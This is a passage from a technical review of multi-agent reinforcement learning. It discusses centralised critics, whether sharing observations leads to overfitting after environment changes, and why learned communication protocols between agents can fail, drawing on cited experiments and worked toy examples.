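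A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the gradient updates vary at least as much with a centralised critic as with separate ones. When the aisle robot enters, a separate critic's value for the action is always 0.8, while a centralised critic's is 1 or −1, depending on the obstacle. Both average 0.8, but the centralised critic's values have a variance of 0.36.

Yu, Velu and colleagues use the centralised critic to reduce variance, which seems to contradict the theorem, but their algorithm, MAPPO, uses the critic differently. The theorem applies to updates that multiply the gradient by the critic's value for the action. MAPPO starts from the rewards the team received, which are noisy with either critic, and subtracts V. Suppose the aisle robot enters half the time. A separate critic estimates V at 0.4, so entering has an advantage of 0.6 when the aisle is clear and −1.4 when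 it is blocked. A centralised critic estimates V at 0.5 when the aisle is clear and −0.5 when it is blocked, so the advantages become 0.5 and −0.5. Here the centralised critic halves the variance of the update and leaves its average unchanged.

Centralised and separate critics performed similarly in most of the tasks that Lyu and colleagues tested in 2021, including StarCraft battles, but separate critics did better in several others. In one of these, Dec-Tiger, two agents can listen for a tiger before each opens a door, and they earn the most by opening the correct door together. Teams with a centralised critic learned to open an agreed door without listening first. In a task where agents must catch a moving target together, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12.

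Papoudakis and colleagues, by contrast, found that centralising A2C's critic gave equal or higher returns in most of their tasks, not only in the four-robot warehouse. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes critics that have finished learning. A centralised critic can be easier to train because it doesn't have to average over teammates' unobserved actions. Better estimates early in training could lead to better policies even though the expected gradients would eventually match.

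The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2024 that agents in many popular benchmarks can observe too much for the differences between critics to show. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms with leading results in StarCraft and football may do worse than standard ones in other cooperative tasks.

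### When the critic receives the true state

Some centralised critics receive the true state of the environment instead of the agents' histories. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover these critics, and Lyu and colleagues prove that they can bias the gradient.

Suppose the aisle robot can spend a step checking for obstacles before it enters. Checking changes what the robot knows but not the state of the warehouse. A critic that receives only the state therefore gives the same estimate whether or not the robot has checked, so it gives the robot no credit for checking. Lyu and colleagues advise against such critics in tasks where agents must actively gather information, and recommend one that receives both the state and the joint history.

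A robot that checks first would still avoid obstacles when 70% of aisles are blocked, so a critic that is biased against rewarding checking might produce a policy that adapts badly to change. This is a conjecture, because the proof concerns the training environment. MAPPO's critic may also be less prone to this bias than one that receives only the state, since the version described by Yu, Velu and colleagues has a memory and, in the best variants, receives the agent's local observation.

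### Could a centralised critic speed up relearning?

Centralised critics may still help after the change, when the team starts to learn again. The aisle example gives this some support. The centralised critic learned that entering is worth 1 when the aisle is clear and −1 when it is blocked, and both values are still correct when blockages become more common, whereas the separate critic's value of 0.8 is out of date.

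An outdated critic does more harm in longer tasks, where the advantage of one step includes the estimated value of the next. If a separate critic still gives the aisle entrance a high value, training will keep reinforcing the robot's choice to drive there. A centralised critic that receives the partner's report of an obstacle could give the entrance a low value straight away.

The benefit of a centralised critic depends on what changed. If blocked aisles only become more common, the critic's training already covered both blocked and clear aisles. But if the warehouse contains a new kind of obstacle, or a delivery earns a different reward, its estimates may be as wrong as those of a separate critic.

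The actor can slow relearning even if the critic is perfect. With a standard policy that chooses between entering and waiting, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of entering. A robot that enters 99% of the time receives an expected update about 25 times smaller than one that enters half the time, because it almost never tries waiting. A centralised critic doesn't change this factor, but an entropy bonus in training can increase it by keeping p further from 1.

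The closest theoretical support comes from Lyu and colleagues (2021), who expect a centralised critic to learn more stably when teammates change their policies. A change in the environment leads to such policy changes because every agent begins to revise its behaviour. But their expectation concerns training in a fixed environment, and in their experiments the steadier gradients from separate critics often mattered more than the centralised critic's stability.

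Yu, Velu and colleagues found that a tighter limit on each PPO update slowed learning on several StarCraft maps, though final performance remained high, and that reusing each batch 15 times hurt results on difficult maps. PPO's settings could therefore affect recovery as much as the critic's input does.

None of these three groups changed the environment after training and measured recovery. The warehouse results of Lee and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the critic from that of PPO.

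A direct test could start with two copies of one trained team. The experimenters would train a centralised critic for one copy and separate critics for the other, with the policies frozen and the warehouse unchanged. They would then change the warehouse and let both copies relearn with the same algorithm and settings. Because the policies would be identical when the warehouse changed, a consistent difference in recovery speed over many runs would come from the critics. Repeating the test with more frequent blockages and with a new kind of obstacle would show whether the benefit is limited to the kinds of situations the critic was trained on.

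## Why policies that see every observation can still overfit

A team can also give the joint observation to the policies that act. The robot at the entrance of the aisle would then see what its partner sees, and could stay out whenever an obstacle blocked the far end. It isn't obvious how this could make a team worse at coping with change, since a policy can ignore extra information. Lee and colleagues suspected that sharing all observations may not cure overfitting, but they based this on a team that shared them only with a critic.

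### The case for sharing everything

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) add messages to a model much like the Dec-POMDP and prove that sharing everything is optimal for a team. They assume that all agents know the same model of the environment and remember everything they have observed and received, and that messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and contain no errors.

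The proof is that a team whose agents share every observation can reproduce the behaviour of any team whose agents send less, for example one bit each. Each agent can work out which messages its teammates would have sent and take the action it would have taken in response. The best policy for the sharing team therefore earns at least as much as any policy for the other team.

Once the agents share everything, they all have the same information, so the Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP, the easier problem of a single controller with an incomplete view. If the observations together reveal the full state, the problem is easier still, and a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time.

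A theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1951 supports the same conclusion for a single decision. If one signal is a blurred or shortened version of another, a decision-maker who receives the fuller signal can do at least as well, whatever the rewards are. A local observation is a joint observation with the teammates' parts removed. Let V_P(π) be the expected reward of policy π when environments come from the distribution P. Then

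max V_P(π) over policies that read o ≥ max V_P(π) over policies that read only oᵢ

where o is the joint observation and oᵢ the local one. The inequality holds because a policy that reads o can ignore everything except oᵢ. In the aisle example, the partner's observation raised the best possible reward both before and after blockages became more common.

A simulated team can meet the assumptions about messages exactly, but the assumption of a known model fails. A team trained on a limited set of environments learns only what those environments had in common, and its implicit model may be wrong elsewhere. Both sides of the inequality use the same distribution P. Training looks for the best policy under P, but after a change the team's score depends on a different distribution, P′. The inequality doesn't determine which of the two trained policies will do better under P′.

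It also compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. A larger input can make them harder to find even if nothing changes after training.

### A door, a sign and a lamp

An example with invented numbers shows how a policy that sees every observation can do worse than one that sees less. A robot has to choose between two doors. Only one is open, and each is open equally often. A sign beside the robot indicates the open door 80% of the time. A teammate in another room can see a lamp that indicates the open door every time in training. After training, the wiring changes and the lamp is right only half of the time.

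| Policy | Correct in training | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Local: follow the sign | 80% | 80% |
| Sharing: follow the lamp | 100% | 50% |
| Best use of both, if the robot knows how reliable the lamp is | 100% | 80% |

The sign and the lamp disagree in 20% of the training episodes, and the lamp is right in all of them. The sharing policy therefore learns to follow the lamp when the two disagree. After the change, it does no better than chance, although the sign is still visible and still right 80% of the time.

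A decision-maker who knew the lamp's new reliability, q, would not make this mistake. If the sign and the lamp err independently, its best possible accuracy is the largest of 0.8, q and 1 − q. When q is 0.5, the decision-maker ignores the lamp and remains 80% accurate. When q is 0.1, it picks the door opposite the one the lamp indicates and is right 90% of the time. Seeing the lamp can raise this decision-maker's accuracy but never lowers it, in agreement with Blackwell's theorem. The trained policy loses accuracy because it relies on the lamp's old reliability.

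After a change, the local policy does better than the sharing policy only if the lamp's reliability falls below 80%. If the lamp were still right 90% of the time, following it would be better than following the sign.

Further learning could correct this, but slowly, because the policy would rarely try following the sign when the two disagree, just as the aisle robot rarely tried waiting.

### Cues that hold only in training

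The more a policy observes, the more cues it may find that predict the right action in training but stop doing so later. The clearest experiments on this come from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives as its main example two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same recordings with the dashboard masked out. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. It fails when it has to drive, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The second network can't see the light, so it has to use the pedestrians to decide when to brake.

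De Haan and colleagues tested this effect by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input in two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. The comparison policies saw the original screen in the games and random noise in place of the action in the control tasks. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings not used for training. But when they acted for themselves, the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the comparison policies, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action made better predictions on those recordings than the comparison policy but scored lower when it played.

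They also cite other researchers' driving experiment, which compared policies with and without access to the car's recent positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but did worse when driving. It averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the policy without it. The collision figures are less certain than their averages suggest, since the 6.49 had a deviation of 5.72.

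Reinforcement learning protects against some of these mistakes. An agent that waited for the brake light before braking would crash in training and lose reward, whereas an imitator never tries out its own actions. De Haan and colleagues use reward in one of their remedies. They train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the environment, and keep the inputs that lead to high returns. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, so adding a teammate's ten inputs to an agent's own ten raises the number of subsets from 1,024 to about a million. The researchers avoid trying every subset by fitting a simple regression to the returns of those they do try.

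Trial and error in the training environment won't teach the robot to ignore the lamp, because following the lamp earns the most reward there. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this observational overfitting, meaning that a policy relies on features of its observations that are irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent in a video game might time its jumps by an on-screen clock, which works only if every level runs on the same schedule.

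Such cues can also arise by accident if there are few training environments. Suppose a team trains on ten warehouse layouts, and in each one either the left or the right aisle is better. A robot observes 71 entries, as in the warehouse benchmark, but here each entry is a yes or no set at random for each layout, regardless of which aisle is better. A given entry has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the better aisle in all ten layouts or being its opposite in all ten. The chance that at least one of the 71 entries does so is about 13%, and adding a teammate's 71 entries raises it to about 24%.

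If the team trains on 20 layouts instead, the chance is less than 0.03% even with both sets of entries. The number of inputs therefore matters much less than the number of different training environments, as long as those environments vary in the relevant way. Lee and colleagues' robots encountered about 10,000 arrangements of obstacles, but always with the same goal tiles. Accidental cues about obstacles should not have held across so many layouts, but a cue tied to the position of the goals could have held in all of them.

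### Combinations the team has rarely met

Sharing observations also spreads the training data over more cases. If each of two agents can receive 100 different local observations, the pair can receive up to 10,000 joint observations. With 5,000 training samples, each agent sees each of its local observations 50 times on average, but the pair sees at most half of the joint observations. If the samples were drawn uniformly at random, repeats would reduce that coverage to about 39%. Three agents could receive up to a million joint observations, and 5,000 samples would cover at most 0.5% of them.

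The problem is usually milder than these figures suggest. Many combinations are impossible, for example because two robots can't stand on the same tile. A neural network can also generalize across combinations by learning that an obstacle straight ahead means the same thing wherever the partner is. But training only rewards the network for getting this right in the combinations that occur.

The combinations of observations that occur in training depend on the team's habits as well as on the environment. Suppose two warehouse robots routinely split the floor, with A working in the left half and B in the right. A has observed every tile on the left, but almost never while B was there too. Someone then moves the requested shelves to the left half, and both robots go there. A local policy for A receives the kind of observation it has received thousands of times. A sharing policy receives that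 familiar view together with an unfamiliar one from B, and its network may respond to the combination in ways that training never corrected.

The local policy may also fail here. Its inputs are familiar, but they don't show that both robots are heading for the same shelf, which it may now need to know. Whether sharing helps or hurts depends on how well the network handles new combinations, which experimenters can only find out by testing it.

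### Not knowing which environment this is

A policy can observe the full current state and still not know how the environment works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. It also receives an image of a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to use the map and skip the windows. Maps of new zoos look different, and if the robot reads them correctly less than 95% of the time, it would have done better by looking through the windows.

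Unlike the lamp, the map is as accurate in the new zoo as in training. The robot fails because it trained on too few maps to learn how to read all the others. A teammate's observation could cause the same failure if it contained the right answer in a form the policy could read only in the training environments.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise the problem in what they call the epistemic POMDP. They start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which a single agent sees the complete state. Let D be the agent's experience in training and M a possible environment. Some environments fit D better than others, and the distribution P(M | D) expresses how plausible each one is. At the start of every episode, nature draws an environment M from this distribution. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. An environment that looked fully observed has thus become partially observed,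 because the agent doesn't know which M it is in. The value of a policy π is its average return over the environments that remain possible:

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this value equals the policy's expected return at test time if the true environment comes from the distribution initially assumed. The proof doesn't cover changes to the environment that this distribution left out.

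The best policy for the epistemic POMDP can be suboptimal in every environment. In an example from the paper, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another earns −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and doing nothing earns 0 in both. An agent that knew which environment it was in would always take the action that earns 1. An agent that doesn't know this and has no memory should always do nothing, because each of the other actions earns −0.5 on average. If the agent can observe and remember its rewards, it should try one of the risky actions once. This loses 0.5 on average in the first step, but the agent then knows which action earns 1.

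Standard training doesn't teach such behaviour, as Ghosh and colleagues showed with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. A correct guess ends the episode, and each wrong guess loses the agent 1 point. The agent they trained with DQN made the same guess at every step, even when its first guess about a new picture was wrong. An agent that moved on to its next most likely answer performed equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones. The DQN agent had no reason to learn this, because in training its first guess was right. Similarly, the robot with the lamp had no reason to learn to try the other door when the first was shut, because in training the lamp never led it to a shut door.

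In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues tested a method based on this idea, LEEP, on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically. LEEP trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish, averaged over five runs. When the researchers trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, but LEEP's score did not decline in this way.

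The experiments use single agents, and none compares a policy that sees more with one that sees less. They are evidence that training on a limited set of levels can make a policy perform worse on other levels. A shared observation can mislead a team when this happens.

Sharing can still help. In the example with two risky actions, one robot could try an action while its partner watched the result, and both would then know which environment they were in. More generally, the argument for sharing applies again if the team optimises its average return over all the environments that remain possible, using the right distribution over them. Additional observations then can't lower the best achievable value. They can do harm when the team is trained as if the sampled environments were the only ones.

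### Teams that gain from a wider view

None of these mechanisms necessarily outweighs the benefit of the additional information. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) directly compares teams with and without shared observations, in environments that stay the same after training. The paper proposes a communication method in which an agent requests one piece of a chosen teammate's observation. Its baselines include teams whose agents received every teammate's observation at each step and teams whose agents received only their own.

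The experiments used a simulated computer network with six attacking agents, StarCraft II battles with three factions, and a football simulator. The table gives the average team reward.

| Environment | IPPO, own view | IPPO, all views | MAPPO, own view | MAPPO, all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network | 1,436 | 1,763 | 990 | 2,110 |
| StarCraft, Protoss | 14.5 | 17.1 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, Terran | 14.4 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
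| StarCraft, Zerg | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Football | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The teams that shared all observations did better in all ten comparisons, though Zhao and colleagues give no measure of variation for these figures. MAPPO has a centralised critic whether or not the actors share observations, so the gains in the MAPPO columns should come mainly from what the actors see. In these environments, the policies benefited from the larger input after five to ten million training steps, so thin coverage did not cancel the gain.

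The results don't show how the teams would cope with change. The opponents followed fixed policies throughout training and evaluation, and only details such as unit types and starting positions varied between episodes. The policies that saw every observation could have earned the scores in the table by relying on cues that hold only against these opponents.

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests teams under new conditions. In its system, COPA, a coach sees the whole environment and periodically sends each player a list of numbers called a strategy. The players see only their surroundings and act on both these and the latest strategy. Training shapes the content of the strategies, so COPA is a form of learned communication with a single sender that sees everything.

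In the first task, agents collect coloured resources, bring them home and catch an occasional invader. Each agent has its own speed and its own skill at collecting each colour. Liu and colleagues trained teams of two to four agents, then tested them without further training on teams of five, teams of six, and teams whose size changed during the episode. They also drew skills and speeds from a continuous range in the tests, whereas each took only three values in training. They compared COPA with teams that had no coach and were trained with a version of QMIX that accepts any number of agents and objects. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 scenarios and five runs, with the published deviations in brackets.

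| Team | Five agents | Six agents | Changing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local views | 96.9 (2.1) | 115.1 (2.1) | 66.2 (1.6) |
| Full view at every fourth step | 93.1 (20.4) | 104.2 (22.6) | 68.9 (12.6) |
| Full view at every step | 157.4 (8.5) | 179.6 (9.8) | 114.3 (6.2) |
| COPA, new strategies every fourth step | 175.6 (1.9) | 203.2 (2.5) | 124.9 (0.9) |

Giving the frozen teams a full view at every step raised their reward by 56% to 73%. This is strong evidence against the idea that policies with a wider view generally do worse in unfamiliar conditions. But the test added agents and new skill levels without changing what the observations meant. A red resource was still worth collecting, and an agent's skill still indicated how much it would earn. The test was therefore about new combinations more than unreliable cues.

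The team that received the full view only every fourth step did hardly better than the team with local views, and its results varied far more between runs. COPA's players also heard from the coach every fourth step, yet they outperformed even the players who always had the full view. One difference is that a COPA player keeps its strategy until the next one arrives, while the full view disappears after one step. Liu and colleagues also found that sending a new strategy every fourth step worked better than sending one every second step, and they suggest that the coach is most useful when it makes the players behave consistently over time.

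Besides its messages, COPA benefits from a training objective that encourages players to act in ways that let a separate network identify their strategies. Without this objective, COPA's rewards in training were only about as high as those of the team with a full view.

### A task where the full view did worse

In the second task, robots put out fires in a 10-by-10 grid of buildings. Teams trained with three to five robots and three to six fires, then played 500 new games without further training, with two to eight robots and up to eight fires. In these games, robots that saw the whole grid did worse than those that saw only their surroundings. In another experiment, COPA's performance in new games fell as Liu and colleagues widened the players' view from a range of one building to the whole grid. COPA with local views did better than teams without a coach, whichever view those teams had.

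Overfitting to a wider view could explain these results, but Liu and colleagues conjecture that the full view makes learning more complicated. If so, the teams with a full view would also have done worse in the training games. The discussion of this task covers only new games, so readers can't tell whether the policies learned the training games well and failed elsewhere or never learned them well. The experiments also used only three runs per method.

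It is also unclear why the full view helped with resources and hurt with fires. One possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues did not test, is that coordination mattered less with the fires, because a robot can be useful by putting out whatever burns nearby. Seeing distant buildings would then help little, and the larger input would still be harder to learn from.

Neither study isolates the effect of sharing observations at execution when the environment changes. Zhao and colleagues share exactly the teammates' observations but don't change the environment. Liu and colleagues change the team's composition, but their full view is the whole state, which can contain much more than all the local observations combined. In the resource task, an agent sees everything within a distance of 0.2 on a square map 1.8 wide, or about 4% of the area, so six agents together could see at most 23%. Jayalath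 and colleagues come close to observation sharing when they test larger teams with a frozen encoder, but they train new policies for each team size.

A direct test could start with the StarCraft teams that Zhao and colleagues trained. Experimenters could freeze the teams whose agents see only their own observations and the teams whose agents see every observation, then run both against an opponent that uses different tactics. As in the test proposed for MAPPO under Shelf-Shift, they would also need to train new teams of both kinds against that opponent for comparison. If the frozen teams that see every observation performed far worse than their newly trained counterparts, while the other frozen teams stayed close to theirs, the wider view would have made the policy depend more on the original opponent. If both kinds fell equally far short, sharing observations would not be the cause.

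## How the learned channel itself can fail

Observations shared between teammates have a fixed format, but the content of a learned message depends on the sender's training, and the receiver has to learn how to use it while the sender is still learning. A team can therefore gain nothing from a working channel, even if the environment never changes. For example, the warehouse robots with reward-driven messages delivered no more shelves than the robots without messages.

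### Finding a convention together

Suppose a target is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A sender sees it and sends one of two symbols, and a receiver then picks a side. The sender sends symbol 1 with probability ½ + s when the target is on the left and ½ − s when it is on the right. The receiver goes left with probability ½ + r after symbol 1 and ½ − r after symbol 2. It then finds the target with probability

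½ + 2sr

At the start of training, s and r are both close to zero. If the receiver ignores the symbols (r = 0), nothing the sender does affects the reward, so the sender has no reason to make its symbols informative. If the symbols are uninformative (s = 0), the receiver has no reason to respond to them. Even if s and r both happen to be 0.05, success rises only from 50% to 50.5%, which ordinary variation in reward can easily hide. Once the receiver responds fully (r = 0.5), the same improvement in the sender raises the reward ten times as much as it does when r = 0.05.

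*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a joint exploration problem. In one test, one agent can find a treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to spend effort searching for it. The paper adds training objectives that encourage senders to send informative messages and receivers to react to them. Teams with both objectives earned more reward, but some runs still failed to find a useful protocol.

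Exploration can also make messages less reliable. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies a sender that learns by Q-learning and sometimes tries a random message. Suppose a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and exploration makes the message wrong 10% of the time. A receiver that wants to minimise its squared error should respond to the message for 1 with an estimate of 0.9. The sender adjusts its messages to compensate for these cautious estimates. In the simulations, the messages ended up highly but not fully informative, although full disclosure would have produced the highest reward. The learners are very simple, so the result may not apply to neural networks. If it does, a team that explores more after a change could make its existing messages less reliable when it needs them.

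### Two bits in three robot tasks

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compares learned messages with an engineered code of the same size. In each of three simulated tasks, one agent sees which of four values a variable has, and the other has to act on that value without seeing it. Every sender can transmit two bits per decision, exactly enough to distinguish four values.

In the first task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. In the second, two robot arms lift a bar and carry it to a target that only one of them can see. The arm that can't see the target also can't observe the bar's position or its partner's hand, so it can't simply follow the bar. In the third, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, and only one knows the destination.

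The engineered sender uses a fixed symbol for each value, and the receiver learns how to respond to it. The learned sender is a variant of DIAL. All teams trained with PPO for 15 million steps, with 25 runs per condition. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Sender | Drone and vehicle | Two arms | Two humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.494 ± 0.124 | 0.999 ± 0.001 |
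| Learned, two bits | 0.983 ± 0.010 | 0.562 ± 0.127 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Engineered, two bits | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.936 ± 0.076 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

The humanoids didn't need messages, probably because each could feel through the handles where the other was going. The vehicle did need them, but less than its score of zero without messages suggests. Without them it learned to stand still, whereas a scripted vehicle that guessed a sector succeeded 24% of the time.

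With the two arms, the learned sender's lead over silence was only 0.068 (p = 0.400), which is no clear benefit, while the engineered sender's lead was 0.441. Both senders had two bits, so a lack of bandwidth can't explain the difference.

The runs fell into two clusters, one with low success and one with high success, which the averages don't show. Some silent teams were in the high-success cluster, perhaps because the arm that saw the target could steer the bar while the other just held it. The learned channel moved only a few more runs into that cluster.

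Chauhan and Bera conclude that physical coupling, meaning how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other, determines the value of communication. Their evidence for this is weaker than that on the two senders, because the three tasks also differ in their robots and goals. The researchers hid the bar's position to vary the coupling within one task, but they didn't run the arms with that information restored.

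The result for the arms also depends on the learning method. RIAL, which uses reward-driven messages, reached a success rate of 0.691. It did beat silence (p = 0.013) but remained 0.245 below the engineered sender. ST-DRU reached 0.486. The main learned system still fell short of the engineered sender when given a centralised critic, with a success rate of 0.531 over 11 runs.

Longer training might help. The learned channel used only one symbol for roughly the first two million steps, and a channel that looked like a failure at a success rate of 0.38 later reached 0.98. No team that started from scratch trained for more than 15 million steps, and all the algorithms tested were from the PPO family.

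These experiments concern a precondition for adaptation: whether the team has a useful protocol at all. They don't test environmental shift, since the teams were trained and tested on the same tasks.

### Giving the sender a competent listener

The learned sender may have failed with the arms because its channel could not represent a useful protocol, because it learned one and then lost it during training, or because it never learned one. To distinguish these explanations, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the final networks of the engineered teams. In those networks, the receiver could already act on a two-bit code, but the sender had never learned to produce one.

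In the formula ½ + 2sr, the warm start makes r large from the beginning. The sender then has an ordinary learning problem, because each symbol already leads to a different response.

Success rose to 0.857, compared with 0.562 for teams that started from scratch. Of the 25 paired runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 tied. The engineered sender was still ahead by 0.079, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.090). Chauhan and Bera conclude that the channel can represent a useful protocol that survives further training, so the difficulty must be in discovering it.

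The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, as they acknowledge. The new runs also started with both arms' movement policies and the critic, which had already been trained for 15 million steps, and then trained for 15 million more.

Warm-started teams may also have succeeded partly because they inherited better movement policies, since even silent teams sometimes succeeded with the bar. The natural control would be a warm-started team with a silent channel. If it stayed near 0.5, the messages would account for most of the improvement, and the case for a failure of discovery would be much stronger.

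### What a short message should contain

Even when a team can find a convention, it matters which information the convention leaves out. Suppose a warehouse robot sees an obstacle on one of 16 tiles, half of them in the left aisle and half in the right, and its partner only has to choose an aisle. The robot needs four bits to name the tile but only one to name the aisle. A one-bit code for whether the obstacle is near the front or the back would describe its position equally well, but it wouldn't help the partner choose an aisle.

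Chauhan and Bera prove a general version of this point. Let H be everything the sender has observed, M its message, and Ψ a summary of H that keeps only what matters for the receiver's choice of action. When the limit on message size is binding, an optimal protocol satisfies

I(H; M | Ψ) = 0

Someone who already knew Ψ would learn nothing more about the sender's observations from the message. An optimal message therefore depends on what changes the value of the receiver's actions, and details that don't affect the receiver's decision only use up space. The researchers report that a language model helped with the proofs, and they checked the theorem's predictions by exact computation on small problems.

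In one of these problems, communication could raise the team's return from 0.80 to a maximum of 1.00. With the same number of bits, a code designed to reconstruct the state as accurately as possible achieved a return of 0.9064, losing 47% of the value of communication (0.0936 of the available 0.20). This percentage depends on the numbers in that problem.

The theorem also assumes that both agents know the environment. A message that is optimal in training may omit information that becomes important when the environment changes. If new shelves allowed crossing between the aisles halfway along, the partner would need to know whether the obstacle was near the front or the back. A one-bit message about the aisle would no longer be enough, but a longer code that described the tile would still work. Protocols pre-trained to reconstruct observations may have this advantage, although Chauhan and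 Bera did not test it.

### Checking that messages change behaviour

A receiver can ignore informative messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages affect the receiver's behaviour. They found that common measures of signalling can be high without positive listening.

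To test whether a receiver uses the channel, an experimenter can hold its observation fixed, replace the message and check whether its action probabilities change. If π(o, m) is the receiver's policy after observation o and message m, the receiver isn't using the channel when π(o, m) = π(o, m′) for every observation o and every pair of messages m and m′. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey, treats this causal effect as the evidence that communication has taken place.

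A message that changes an agent's behaviour may still be harmful. For example, a message that sends a robot down a blocked aisle influences it as much as one that keeps it out. To find out whether messages help a team adapt, experimenters would need to intervene on the messages before and after the distribution shift and measure reward as well as actions.

### Partners from different training runs

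The two-symbol game has two equally good conventions, because either symbol can mean "left". A sender that learned one convention would always mislead a receiver that learned the other. With four values and four symbols, there are 24 equally good conventions, and nothing in training favors the one that another team found.

Chauhan and Bera tested this in the drone task, where learning had succeeded. Drones and vehicles from the same run succeeded 98.0% of the time. When the researchers paired each drone with the vehicles from the 24 other runs, success fell to 14.4%. A scripted vehicle that received no messages succeeded 24% of the time, so a misunderstood message can be worse than no message at all.

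Relabelling the symbols didn't solve the problem. The best single relabelling for each pair recovered about 17% of the lost success, but a shuffled control also recovered about 9%. The protocols seem to have differed in more than their labels. The messages carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle should steer, and each run may have mixed the two differently.

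A new partner changes the receiver's environment even if the warehouse stays the same. An operator who replaced a broken robot with one from another training run could lose the benefit of communication, although the replacement and its new partner had each worked perfectly with their original partners.

In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, Cope and Schoots (2024) found the same weakness in a simpler game, and found a way around it. A teacher and a student first see three observations together while the teacher sends a symbol for each. Then only the teacher sees one of the three and has to tell the student which it is. Pairs trained together were always right, but when the teacher and student came from different training runs, they were right only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

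The researchers then shuffled the symbols at the start of every training episode, so that no symbol had a lasting meaning. The students learned to work out the code from the shared observations, and success with strangers rose to 96%. The game had only three observations and five symbols, and guaranteed a period in which the student could see what each symbol referred to. The vehicle in the drone task has no such period, because it can't sense the goal from more than 0.7 metres away.

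### Overfitting to the training partner

A protocol can also fail between partners who trained together if they have to communicate about something new. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a Lewis game, where a speaker describes an object and a listener has to reconstruct it from the message. Each object had six attributes with ten possible values each, which gives a million possible objects. The agents trained on 4,000 of them.

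The researchers split the agents' loss into two parts:

L = H(X | M) + E[ D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) ]

The first part, the information loss, measures how uncertain the object X remains given the message M. It is zero if every message refers to a single object. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the listener ρ is from ρ*, the best possible listener for that speaker's messages.

A learned channel can fail even when its messages lose little information. A speaker could give each of the million objects a different but arbitrary name. The messages would be unambiguous, but a listener that had learned 4,000 names couldn't interpret the others. If the speaker instead used one symbol for each attribute, the listener could understand new combinations.

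In the experiments, the information loss fell close to zero for both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for training objects but rose for new ones, so the pair was getting worse at communicating about new objects as it improved on the training objects.

Rita and colleagues then reset the listener after each of the speaker's updates and retrained it only until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. Averaged over six runs, fresh listeners trained on the speaker's messages identified 95% of the attributes of new objects, compared with 58% when the speaker and original listener had trained continuously. Because the researchers tested fresh listeners, the difference reflects the quality of the messages and not just the original listener's mistakes. An overfitted listener had apparently led the speaker to develop a language that was harder for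 new listeners to learn.

More varied training data reduced the problem. In a version with photographs of faces and the full training set, continuous training scored 0.94 and the improved procedure scored 0.97. With 1% of the data, they scored 0.39 and 0.69, respectively.

The new objects came from the same pool as the training objects, so none of these tests involved a distribution shift. But the warehouse robots of Lee and colleagues also trained together continuously, and their protocols could have overfitted in the same way. One could train a new receiver on the messages of a frozen warehouse sender, both in the original layout and after Shelf-Shift, to help show whether the messages or the old receiver had failed.

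### What a generalisation bound covers

A generalisation bound limits how far a system's average loss on new data can differ from its loss on the training data. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, derive one for agents that learn to communicate. It has an adjustable parameter, and for one convenient choice it simplifies to

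error ≤ 2σ √( D / (nδ) )

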